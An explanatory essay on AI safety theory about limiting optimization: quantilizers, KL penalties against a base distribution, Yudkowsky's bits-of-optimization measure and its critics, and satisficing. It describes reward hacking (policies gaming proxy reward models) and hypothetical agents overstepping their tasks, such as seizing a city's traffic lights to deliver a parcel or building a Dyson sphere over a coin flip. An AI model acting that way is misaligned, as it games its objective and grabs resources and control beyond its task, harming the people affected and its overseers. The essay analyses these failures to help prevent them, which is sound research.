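# Defining optimization strength without a base distribution

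## What a base distribution does when optimization is limited

In the study of artificial agents, optimization means selecting actions or outcomes that rank high by some standard. A chess program optimizes when it searches for winning moves, and a training procedure optimizes when it adjusts a language model until its answers get high ratings. More optimization usually helps, but the standards people write down are imperfect, and a system that optimizes hard enough for an imperfect standard can produce outcomes its designers never wanted. Researchers in AI safety have therefore looked for ways to limit how hard a system optimizes. Some call the aim mild optimization, which means doing a task adequately without searching for extreme solutions.

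Quantilizers and KL penalties, the two best-known ways to limit optimization, both measure it against a base distribution. This is a set of probabilities for the available actions (or outcomes) that somebody takes as the unoptimized starting point. It might describe what a human would do, or what a language model does before its last round of training. By these measures, a system optimizes too hard if its behaviour is too far from that starting point. This raises the question of whether anyone can say that a system optimizes too hard without first choosing something to compare it with.

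### Preferences, utilities and proxies

The simplest description of what an agent wants is a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A ranking is enough to make choices when outcomes are certain, but choosing between gambles also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Theorists therefore give each outcome a number, its utility, and rank gambles by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

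Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and then adding any constant leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. This is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, is an example. So an agent that reaches utility 900 has not necessarily optimized harder than one that reaches 9, since their scales may be unrelated. A measure of optimization strength has to get its zero and its unit from something other than the raw numbers. A base distribution is one source, because the probability that it produces an outcome at least as good as the agent's is the same on every scale.

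The other difficulty is that the machine's stated objective is a proxy, and is rarely the one people have in mind. The usual warning is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this happens in training. Early on, a high proxy score accompanies real quality. Strong optimization then moves the system towards outputs that were scarce in the data used to build the proxy, where the score is no longer a reliable measure of quality.

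*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A generator produces output A with probability 0.49, B with 0.49 and C with 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious score that is very high for C, giving 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. Over the generator's normal output, the proxy correlates well with true quality, at about 0.88. But a system that maximizes the proxy produces C every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

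Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a theorem about proxies that score only outcomes. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can bring about very little. A fully capable maximizer is safe only if its proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true objective, enough to identify a safe outcome and fallbacks for all the cases in which that outcome is unreachable. For a coding agent that looks after an energy grid, they suggest a figure of millions or billions of terabytes. The basic theorem makes the harsh assumption that each outcome's value is independent of the others. An extension gives all the outcomes in a cluster the same value, and they argue that the requirement can stay just as large.

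### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to the maximizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution B by estimated expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from those actions in proportion to B. When q = 1, the agent imitates B. Carey (2019) notes in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that as q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions to which B gives nonzero probability.

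In the example with three outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps all of C's probability (0.02) and nearly all of A's (0.48). It produces C 4% of the time and A 96%, for an average quality of 0.88, which is higher than that of either the base distribution or the maximizer.

The safety argument is short. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Throwing away part of the base and scaling up the rest multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q:

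Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Now let c(a) be a cost that the utility function leaves out, zero or positive for every action. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(a) c(a)

So the expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, an agent that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows what the cost is.

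The converse also holds. If an agent gives some action a probability above B(a)/q, it violates the bound under a cost function that puts all the harm on that action. To guarantee the bound for every cost function, an agent must therefore keep every action's probability at or below B(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the most utility under this cap, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving on to worse ones.

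All of this depends on B. If the base has a 1% chance of disaster, the bound for q = 0.01 is a 100% chance, which rules nothing out. MIRI acknowledged that the result depends strongly on how the designers specify the distribution, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factors multiply across decisions, so an agent that quantilizes separately at two decisions, with q = 1/8 each time, has a bound of 64 times the base probability rather than 8 times.

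The requirement that hidden costs be zero or positive matters too. Carey splits true performance into the stated reward and an unstated remainder, and finds that the quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the remainder has an upper limit. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. In his experiments on three simulated control and game tasks, the quantilizers beat the maximizers, which gamed their stated rewards. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation on a hopping robot, but it did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

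### KL penalties

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. The limit that developers do build in uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a system that takes actions with probabilities P(a), it is

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / B(a) )

The result is in bits. It is zero when P and B are the same, and infinite if anything with positive probability under P has zero probability under B. With natural logarithms, which are more common in machine learning, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

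Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard objective: make the expected reward U, minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before this training, as large as possible. The number β is the price of distance. In nats, the distribution that solves this problem is

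P*(a) = B(a) · e^(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, where several fields found it independently. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a proof of a few lines. For any P, the penalized objective equals β·ln Z minus β·KL(P‖P*). The first term does not depend on P. The second is smallest, namely zero, exactly when P = P*.

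Under the penalty, optimization reweights the base distribution toward outputs with higher reward, more strongly as β falls. In the example with three outputs, β = 0.05 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.86. At β = 0.01 average quality falls to 0.78, and at β = 0.001 the system produces almost nothing but C. Real models behave in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized against the smaller ones. As KL from the initial model grew, the score given by the large reward model rose and then fell.

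Researchers still measure optimization this way. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe keeping a trained system within a set KL budget of a reference as the consensus recipe. They prove that if true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats allows an improvement of at most σ√(2K) over the base. The data used to train the proxy also limit improvement, so the budget should grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. A larger budget risks overoptimizing the proxy.

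KL has weaknesses even when everyone agrees on the base. One is that β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, β must also double to leave the behaviour unchanged, so β alone does not measure optimization strength. A quantilizer's q does not have this problem, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores of their reward models so that the initial model averaged zero, so the base supplied the zero point of the utility scale as well as the starting point for measuring KL distance.

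KL is also an average, whereas the quantilizer caps every action separately. Suppose the base gives an answer with a proxy score of one million once in 100 million tries, and that score is pure error. A system that gives such answers once in 100,000 tries gains about 10 points of average score, yet its KL from the base is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make those answers at most ten times as common, gaining at most about a tenth of a point. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that where the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are rare, but not rare enough), some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no KL from the base, while doing no better than the base on true utility. Two open reward models that they tested looked light-tailed, so the result is mostly a warning about future rewards.

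Theory mostly doesn't settle which limit to prefer. A commenter on the forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* pointed out that almost every sensible penalty, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Choosing a limit therefore means deciding which worst-case problem resembles the real one.

The 2022 experiments exposed the most serious weakness of KL as a measure of optimization strength. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the top score. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same gain. A system can move away from its base in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. The two methods looked much more alike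 when plotted against the proxy score.

A base distribution can also be part of the definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes given how people normally drive. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. The paper also favours measuring the distance between two policies by the chi-squared divergence between the situations they visit, which did better than KL in its tests. Without a base distribution, we lose a unit of measurement, the record of where the proxy tracked the true reward, and the threshold below which the result counts as harm.

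### Ten bits or one

Suppose an agent has 1,024 possible actions, no two equally good, and always takes the best one. Under a uniform base, which gives every action the same chance, the probability of doing as well is 1/1,024. Bits of optimization measure how rare a result is under the base, and since 1,024 is 2^10, the agent shows 10 bits. If the base instead picks the best action half the time, the probability of doing as well is 1/2, and the agent shows 1 bit. KL divergence gives the same two figures.

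The agent takes the same action with the same consequences whichever base distribution we use, but its measured optimization strength changes with the base. It is zero bits if the base always picks the best action, and about 20 bits if the base picks it once in a million tries.

The uniform base distribution depends on how someone lists the actions, so it is not a neutral choice. Suppose the list has 1,024 actions and the agent picks the single best one, which is to wait. This counts as 10 bits of optimization. If a second engineer replaces "wait" with 1,024 different lengths of waiting, all equally good, the new list has 2,047 entries, of which 1,024 are best. A uniform choice from the new list does as well as the agent about half the time, so the measure falls from 10 bits to about 1.

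A method can also use a uniform base implicitly. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely. Dymetman shows that, with k actions, the KL divergence from a uniform base is log k minus the entropy, so the bonus is equivalent to a penalty on KL divergence from that base.

The figures are still useful. If the second base records how people have actually behaved, then 1 bit means that the agent can do at most twice as much harm as behavior people have already lived with. The 10-bit figure permits a factor of 1,024, but relative to a base that takes this particular action far less often. Both bounds hold because each describes the agent relative to a particular base. They conflict only if someone treats the number of bits as a property of the agent alone. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* similarly notes that q matches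 earlier measures of optimization power when they use the same base, and differs from them by a constant when their base is broader.

### What "without a base distribution" could mean

Someone who asks for a measure without a base distribution may want a measure with no reference at all, one whose reference is fixed by the problem or by mathematics instead of picked by a designer, or one that measures the process instead of the rarity of the result. A proposal can meet one of these requests and fail the others.

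A measure with no reference at all would depend only on the agent's preferences, the available options and what the agent brought about. It would give the agent with 1,024 actions a single value, which the second engineer's list would not change. A positive affine transformation of the agent's utility function could not change the value either, since it leaves the agent's preferences the same. This is the most demanding request, and it is closest to what people seem to mean when they call a system a powerful optimizer without further comment.

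A fixed reference requires less, and Marklund and colleagues have one in their model. They define optimization pressure through a KL penalty, using a base that is computed rather than sampled from human behaviour. The base is the uniform distribution over the policies that do best on average before the agent has learned anything about its environment or its objective. If the problem comes with prior probabilities, they determine the base, so nobody has to choose it. But the priors still need a source, and a uniform choice among tied policies is open to the same relisting trick as a uniform choice among actions.

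The remaining possibility is to measure effort, meaning the computation, search or resources that the system uses. Aouad and colleagues use "optimization effort" differently, for a KL budget, which is a distance. In practice, effort and distance can stand in for each other. Marklund and colleagues list both early stopping and closeness to a base policy as ways to constrain a system, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the true score much as early stopping would. But different amounts of effort can produce the same result. An agent that tests all 1,024 actions does far more work than one that remembers the answer from last time, yet both take the same action.

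Best-of-n sampling shows that what a given amount of work achieves can also depend on a reference distribution. The n answers are drawn from a base, and the best of a thousand answers from a capable model is very different from the best of a thousand strings of random characters. Yet n is the same in both cases, and so is the KL divergence from the base, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats if there are no ties, or about 6 for n = 1,000.

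## Counting bits of optimization: the measure of 2008

Counting optimization in bits goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from a Toyota Corolla, which he takes to contain roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost every arrangement of those atoms is not a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Better cars are possible, but the Corolla's designers still had to hit a minute target among the possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposed to measure how small that target is.

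### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a rule that gives the size of any group of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller treatment six weeks later, calls this rule a measure of the space of outcomes. When the number of outcomes is finite, the measure can be a count.

First, rank the outcomes from worst to best. Next, take the outcome that actually happened and add up the measure of every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the outcome itself. Divide by the measure of the whole space. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

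bits = −log₂( measure of outcomes at least as good / measure of all outcomes )

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which revisits the question, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes, the best and the second best, are at least as good as the one achieved, so the fraction is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits. The worst would score zero, since every outcome is at least as good.

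Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the raw fractions for real achievements are unmanageably small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also allows scores from independent tasks to be added. If an agent hits a target covering a quarter of the space in one task (2 bits) and an eighth of the space in another (3 bits), it hits 1/32 of the combined space (5 bits).

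One reader found it strange that the bits add up. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits after solving it once and 6 bits after solving it twice, though it is the same machine. The reader suggested keeping Yudkowsky's formula for the optimization on a single occasion and defining the machine's power as its expected score.

The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the scale of the utility function does not matter, which was part of the point. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from October 2008, Yudkowsky considers measuring a mind by the average utility it achieves, but rejects this because it gives no way to compare minds with different utility functions. However, the formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or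 barely better than the worst, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts this as a defect.

### The base distribution inside the measure

Dividing a measure on the space of outcomes by its total gives a probability distribution. Counting eight outcomes is the same as giving each a probability of 1/8. The fraction in the formula is then the probability that a random draw does at least as well as the agent. So the 2008 measure has a base distribution, which someone must supply before anyone can compute a score.

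Yudkowsky was open about using a base distribution. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the measure as a prior that gives the unoptimized probabilities, and *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* names simple random selection as the base case. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a "default distribution" in its definition, which represents what someone believes would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

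Counting possibilities and forecasting what would happen without the agent can give very different scores. A comment on the 2023 post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the room would have a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner instead counts two possible states, tidy and untidy, the robot scores 1 bit. If the owner counts arrangements of 50 objects, each with ten possible places and one right place, the robot scores about 166 bits.

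Counting is also easy to abuse. Another commenter on the 2023 post proposed a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in various ways. If there are a million of the latter, anything that prefers ordinary physics scores about 20 bits without doing anything. The obvious remedy is to give the impossible outcomes almost no probability, but then the measure depends on predicted probabilities instead of a count.

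People often use another base without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that when a solution seems obvious to people, they consider it probable and give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Their base already contains a good deal of human intelligence. He thought people kept saying that AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing programs with a competent human's first idea, and the programs fell short of it.

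### The same outcome in two coordinates

Equal probabilities have a definite meaning for a finite list once somebody has fixed the list, but not for a continuous range.

Suppose that an outcome is a number x between 0 and 1, that higher is better, and that the agent reaches 0.9. If the base distribution spreads x evenly over the range, a tenth of it lies at 0.9 or above, and the score is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the base spreads x² evenly instead, the share at 0.9 or above is 0.19, because x is at least 0.9 exactly when x² is at least 0.81. The score is then log₂(1/0.19), or 2.40 bits, even though the agent, its ranking and its result are the same.

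Either choice can look natural. If x is a vehicle's speed as a fraction of its top speed, then x² is its kinetic energy as a fraction of the maximum, and an engineer might reasonably divide either one into equal steps. Spreading x^10 evenly gives a score of 0.62 bits for reaching 0.9, and spreading the tenth root of x evenly gives 6.58 bits. With the right power of x, this score can be any positive number.

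A comment on *draft introduction to optimization* explains that the calculation uses all the probability on one side of a number, which is usually more than zero, so the problem is not that each exact number has probability zero.

Changing coordinates keeps the results for a single goal in the same order, because under any one base an outcome the agent prefers scores at least as high as one it likes less. But it can change which of two agents with different goals scores higher. If a second agent prefers low numbers and reaches 0.15, it scores 2.74 bits with x spread evenly, less than the first agent's 3.32. With x² spread evenly, it scores 5.47 bits, more than twice the first agent's 2.40. Yudkowsky wanted the measure partly so that he could compare minds with different preferences, but the choice of coordinates decides which of these two agents is stronger.

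Readers of *Optimization* came close to this example in 2008. One suggested comparing a hard search space with an easy one by transforming the first into the coordinates of the second. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, replied that the simplest such transformation sorts all the points by desirability. Anyone can then pick the first point, but whoever did the sorting has already solved the problem. A third reader asked whether such a transformation was just a different measure on the original space, which is what the example with x² shows.

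Another commenter asked Yudkowsky how to choose a measure, since real solutions are not discrete and can't be counted. Yudkowsky had already told Legg that this was an advanced topic, and had sketched a connection with search, in which the places a searcher looks first behave like places with a large measure. He added that anyone who replaces equal probabilities with something else is bringing their own intelligence into the problem. That warning is fair for a finite list, but on a continuous range someone has to choose the coordinates before "equal probabilities" means anything, so there is no neutral option to depart from. One commenter suggested a universal prior, which favours outcomes that short programs can produce.

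### A coin, ten million bits and the cost of searching

The score depends on how rare the result is under the base, not on what the agent did to get it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy, to power an endless effort to make sure the coin is gone. A coin fails to land heads about half the time anyway, so the AI scores at most about 1 bit.

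This is the 2008 objection that matters most for safety. The Dyson sphere is the only alarming thing about the AI, and a rule limiting the AI to 1 bit would permit it. The base distribution here covers the ways the coin can land. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 uses a base distribution over actions instead, and can at most double the tiny probability that distribution gives to building a Dyson sphere. A 1-bit limit can therefore constrain an AI tightly or hardly at all, depending on what the base distribution covers.

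Yudkowsky's posts already contain part of an answer. For an agent with a utility function, he suggests scoring its plan instead of the outcome, by the share of possible plans with equal or greater expected utility. If only one plan in a billion makes heads at least as unlikely as the Dyson sphere plan does, that plan scores about 30 bits. This version requires a base distribution over plans. Someone must also estimate how well each plan would work, and Yudkowsky notes that an observer less clever than the agent will underestimate the agent's optimization power.

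Other readers looked for trivial tasks with enormous scores. One proposed two problems, each requiring an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the output must be a sound file of a pleasant song. The first problem has exactly two solutions, all zeros and all ones, out of 2^10,000,000 strings, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. The second has far more solutions, so it scores lower. Yet the second is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. The reader also asked about a complicated routing problem with only two acceptable answers. If those answers are ten million bits long, solving it scores the same as printing ten million zeros.

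Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once and doesn't notice the work of finding it. For someone who tries strings at random, with a tester that reveals nothing about how it works, the problem with two solutions is harder. A commenter countered that if the tester graded each string, and the searcher could learn from the grades, the first problem would again be much easier. A problem's difficulty therefore depends on the available feedback, which the formula does not include.

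Phil Goetz, another reader, made a similar point with geometry. The task is to find the point closest to the origin in a space of any size and any number of dimensions. Enlarging the space does not make this harder, because a searcher can always tell which way to go. But in 100 dimensions, doubling the range of every coordinate adds 100 bits to the score for getting equally close to the origin. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

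Yudkowsky's answer was to separate three things: how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence goes into solving it. His example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. After one large effort, its programmers could win as many games as they liked at the press of a button, but the machine still exerted optimization power in every game. He said much the same of a program that plays perfect checkers, which he called the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, if not the most efficient.

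The distinction is coherent, but anyone who draws it concedes most of Legg's argument. If the score describes only how rare a result was, a high score on one task is no reason to expect a high score on another, and people worry about a powerful optimizer because they expect its success to carry over between tasks. Yudkowsky accepted something close to this. He uses "intelligence" to mean *efficient* optimization across many domains, so raw bits in a single domain are not enough.

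The word "efficient" was also his answer to Tim Tyler, who complained that the score leaves out the number of trials, the time and the resources. Tyler wrote that by such a measure the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. The score does correspond to an amount of work when the search draws outcomes at random from the base. Matching a result of b bits then takes 2^b draws on average, or about a million draws for 20 bits. The score does not tell us how much work any cleverer method needs.

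In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense, and by the end of October Yudkowsky agreed that the division was "handwaving". In his example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computer operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. Random search would need about a trillion times as many draws to get 80 bits as to get 40, while the second mind needed only twice the computation.

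Yudkowsky said that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Richard Kennaway suggested another fix, bits per second, in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*. He immediately saw that this figure would rise with clock speed, even though running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

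### Taking the agent out of the picture

If the base distribution describes what would happen without an optimizer, defining it requires working out what the world would look like with the optimizer removed. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, argued in 2023 that this step is close to circular.

He used an example of Yudkowsky's, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will arrive. Suppose the drive has ten intersections with three ways to go at each, and only one of the 59,049 routes reaches the airport in time. If the base has the friend turning at random, an arrival on time scores about 16 bits. But the visitor actually believes that they will get there whichever way the friend turns, and under those beliefs the arrival scores almost nothing.

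To get the 16 bits, the visitor has to forget that the friend is competent while remembering everything else about the car, the streets and the airport. How to do this is fairly clear with a single driver, but Demski suspected that a general procedure would at some point need an agency detector to identify what to forget. He therefore thought the measure works better for checking agents that somebody has already found than for finding them. His own alternative still compares an agent with a base distribution, but that distribution can be an observer's honest beliefs.

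A reader of *Optimization* ran into the same difficulty in 2008. He imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running identical software, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get itself out. If the energy counts as part of the optimizer, the two are unequal. If it counts as part of the surroundings, they are equally powerful but will have very different effects on the future. He asked how much of the universe to include to get a unique answer. Yudkowsky replied to a similar question, about people who inherit the tools and discoveries of others. He said this was why he spoke of "optimization processes", since producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That description is reasonable, but it leaves the boundary between optimizer and surroundings undefined, and the base changes with the boundary.

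### A fact about the world or about the observer

The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* turned into a dispute about what kind of thing the score is. One critic objected to measuring optimization by how narrow a target an agent hits according to somebody's prior, because the more a person knows about how an agent works, the less surprising its results become. It seemed to follow that learning about an agent makes it less of an optimizer, and that a programmer who completely understands an algorithm has not written an optimization algorithm at all.

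The reply was that the measure directly applies Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising beliefs by comparing how probable the evidence is under rival hypotheses. The score measures how surprised someone would be if they believed that no optimizer was present, though nobody has to hold that belief. *Measuring Optimization Power* supports this reading, since it describes the score as how surprising the event would be on the hypothesis that there were no optimization processes around. The owner of the tidying robot can study its code for a year, and the score will still be 11 bits, because it is calculated from beliefs about the room without the robot.

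This reply answers the objection about knowing the agent too well, but the score still depends on the observer. The more certain an observer is that the room would have stayed untidy, the higher the same robot scores, without limit. Another critic put the general complaint in terms of map and territory, saying that optimization presumably happens in the world, so it is odd for its amount to depend on probabilities in somebody's head.

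A defender of the measure proposed replacing the imagined worlds with a controlled experiment that compares what happens in the messy room with and without the robot. This would make the base distribution measurable if someone could repeat the situation often enough. Checking the figure of 1/2,048 would take thousands of rooms, and checking a score of 40 bits would take trillions of repetitions. Nobody can rerun the whole world without a particular AI to see how things would have gone.

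The Bayesian reading also has a weakness, which a commenter noticed in 2008. Evidence for an optimizer depends on how much more probable the observed outcome is with an optimizer than without one. The score instead uses the probability, without an optimizer, of the observed outcome *or anything better*, as a p-value does. If we know that any optimizer in this setting would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though random chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

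The measure also depends on where the ranking comes from. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking pattern, somebody could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that pattern, which would credit the mind with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's test is whether describing the mind's goal and power shortens the total description of what happens. Here it doesn't, since it takes 30 bits to specify the pattern the mind wanted. The test rules out goals invented after the fact, but it doesn't supply the base distribution.

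One of the critics in 2023 called supplying the base distribution "the entire problem". A measure of optimization should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and it will if the base gives tacos a low probability in deserts. But whoever assigns that probability has already worked out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was for. The critic still expected a correct default distribution to exist, and to depend on facts about the world as well as on what the observer knows.

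Another commenter in the same discussion believed, without offering proof, that anyone who tried to measure optimization without a prior over what would otherwise have happened would in effect be choosing one while pretending to be objective.

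## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

People often stop at good enough without thinking about probabilities. Someone who needs a hotel might set a limit of $120 and book the first decent room within it. The economist Herbert Simon named this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It looks like a way to limit optimization without a base distribution, since the designer only has to choose a threshold and the agent can stop at any option that meets it.

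### Simon's aspiration level

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to describe how people with limited knowledge and time make decisions. Economists usually assumed that a chooser could value every possible outcome and find the best action. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in complicated situations. His simpler chooser values satisfactory outcomes at 1 and unsatisfactory ones at 0, with the boundary at an "aspiration level". The chooser then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

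Simon's example is a homeowner who considers $15,000 an acceptable price for the house. One objection is that the owner would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One of Simon's replies was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Looking for a good option instead of the best one also saves work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves of a chess game could go about 10^24 ways, but in two positions he tried, a search for a clearly good move needed fewer than 100 lines of play.

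Checking whether a plan reaches a utility threshold doesn't require a base distribution. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the result, as long as the threshold is rescaled in the same way.

Choosing the threshold is harder. In an appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for the house on each day, which is the average price the owner can expect by refusing that day's offers and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose the owner gets one offer a day for three days and must accept the third if the first two are refused. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The last offer averages $15,000, so that is the right threshold for the second day. The second day's offer has a one-in-two chance of beating that threshold, and offers that do average $17,500. The owner can therefore expect $16,250 from the second day onwards, which is the right threshold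 for the first day.

These thresholds come from the distribution of offers. Simon thought real sellers lack that information, so they start with a high threshold, watch the offers and adjust it. He suggested more generally that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Such a threshold still depends on which options are usually available, though nobody has to write the distribution down.

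A designer can avoid these problems by picking a number for the satisfaction level, but that number may be higher than any option can reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. If the level is too high, the agent's exploration never settles. The paper therefore compares a fixed level with one that the agent adjusts from its observations, much as Simon's sellers do.

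### A task worth one or zero

The simplest version for AI keeps a maximizer and gives it a modest goal. Suppose an agent has to get a parcel across a city by noon. Its utility is 1 if the parcel arrives in time and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by delivering more parcels. It has three plans:

- send one van, which succeeds with probability 0.96;
- send a spare van as well, in case the first breaks down, which succeeds with probability 0.999;
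- take over the city's traffic lights and clear the roads, which succeeds with probability 0.9999.

With this utility function, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. Taking over the traffic lights has an expected utility 0.0009 higher than sending a spare van, and the utility function includes nothing that offsets this gain, so the agent takes over the traffic lights. If it then thinks of something that raises the probability to 0.99999, it does that too. Utility cannot exceed 1, but in an uncertain world the probability of success can keep rising towards 1. As long as using more resources always helps a little, the agent never has a reason to stop.

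*Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the same problem for an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it would always rather become more certain that there are ten than do nothing.

Penalizing resource use would make the agent stop eventually. Suppose each further precaution cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of its previous value and carries a penalty of a millionth of a unit of utility. Starting from a 0.999 chance of success, the agent takes three more precautions and stops at 0.999999, because the penalty for a fourth would exceed the gain. But the agent limits its use only of the resources that the designer penalizes. If the penalty covers fuel and wages but not other people's use of the roads, the agent may still take over the traffic lights.

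### A threshold on expected utility

The other version changes the decision rule so that the agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This is an improvement, because the one-van plan, at 0.96, is good enough and the agent doesn't have to go further. But taking over the traffic lights, at 0.9999, also meets the threshold, so the agent may still do it.

Bostrom suggested building agents that satisfice in this way. Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) replied that this would work well if the system found easy strategies before extreme ones. In their example, a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success might first consider making as many as physically possible, which could easily meet the requirement. Bostrom also acknowledged this flaw.

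A threshold on expected utility can also accept plans that almost always fail. Suppose each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the threshold is 9. A commenter on a 2011 post about satisficers pointed out that a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes. Capping the utility at 9 before taking the expectation makes the gamble nearly worthless. But an agent that maximizes the capped utility again has a reason to keep checking its paperclips forever.

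*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI should meet several thresholds at once, without letting a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on another. The proposal draws on post-growth economics, which rejects endless growth as a goal. Some of the paper's limits are ceilings, such as caps on the energy that data centres use. A ceiling can rule out an extreme plan directly if someone has foreseen what needs to be limited.

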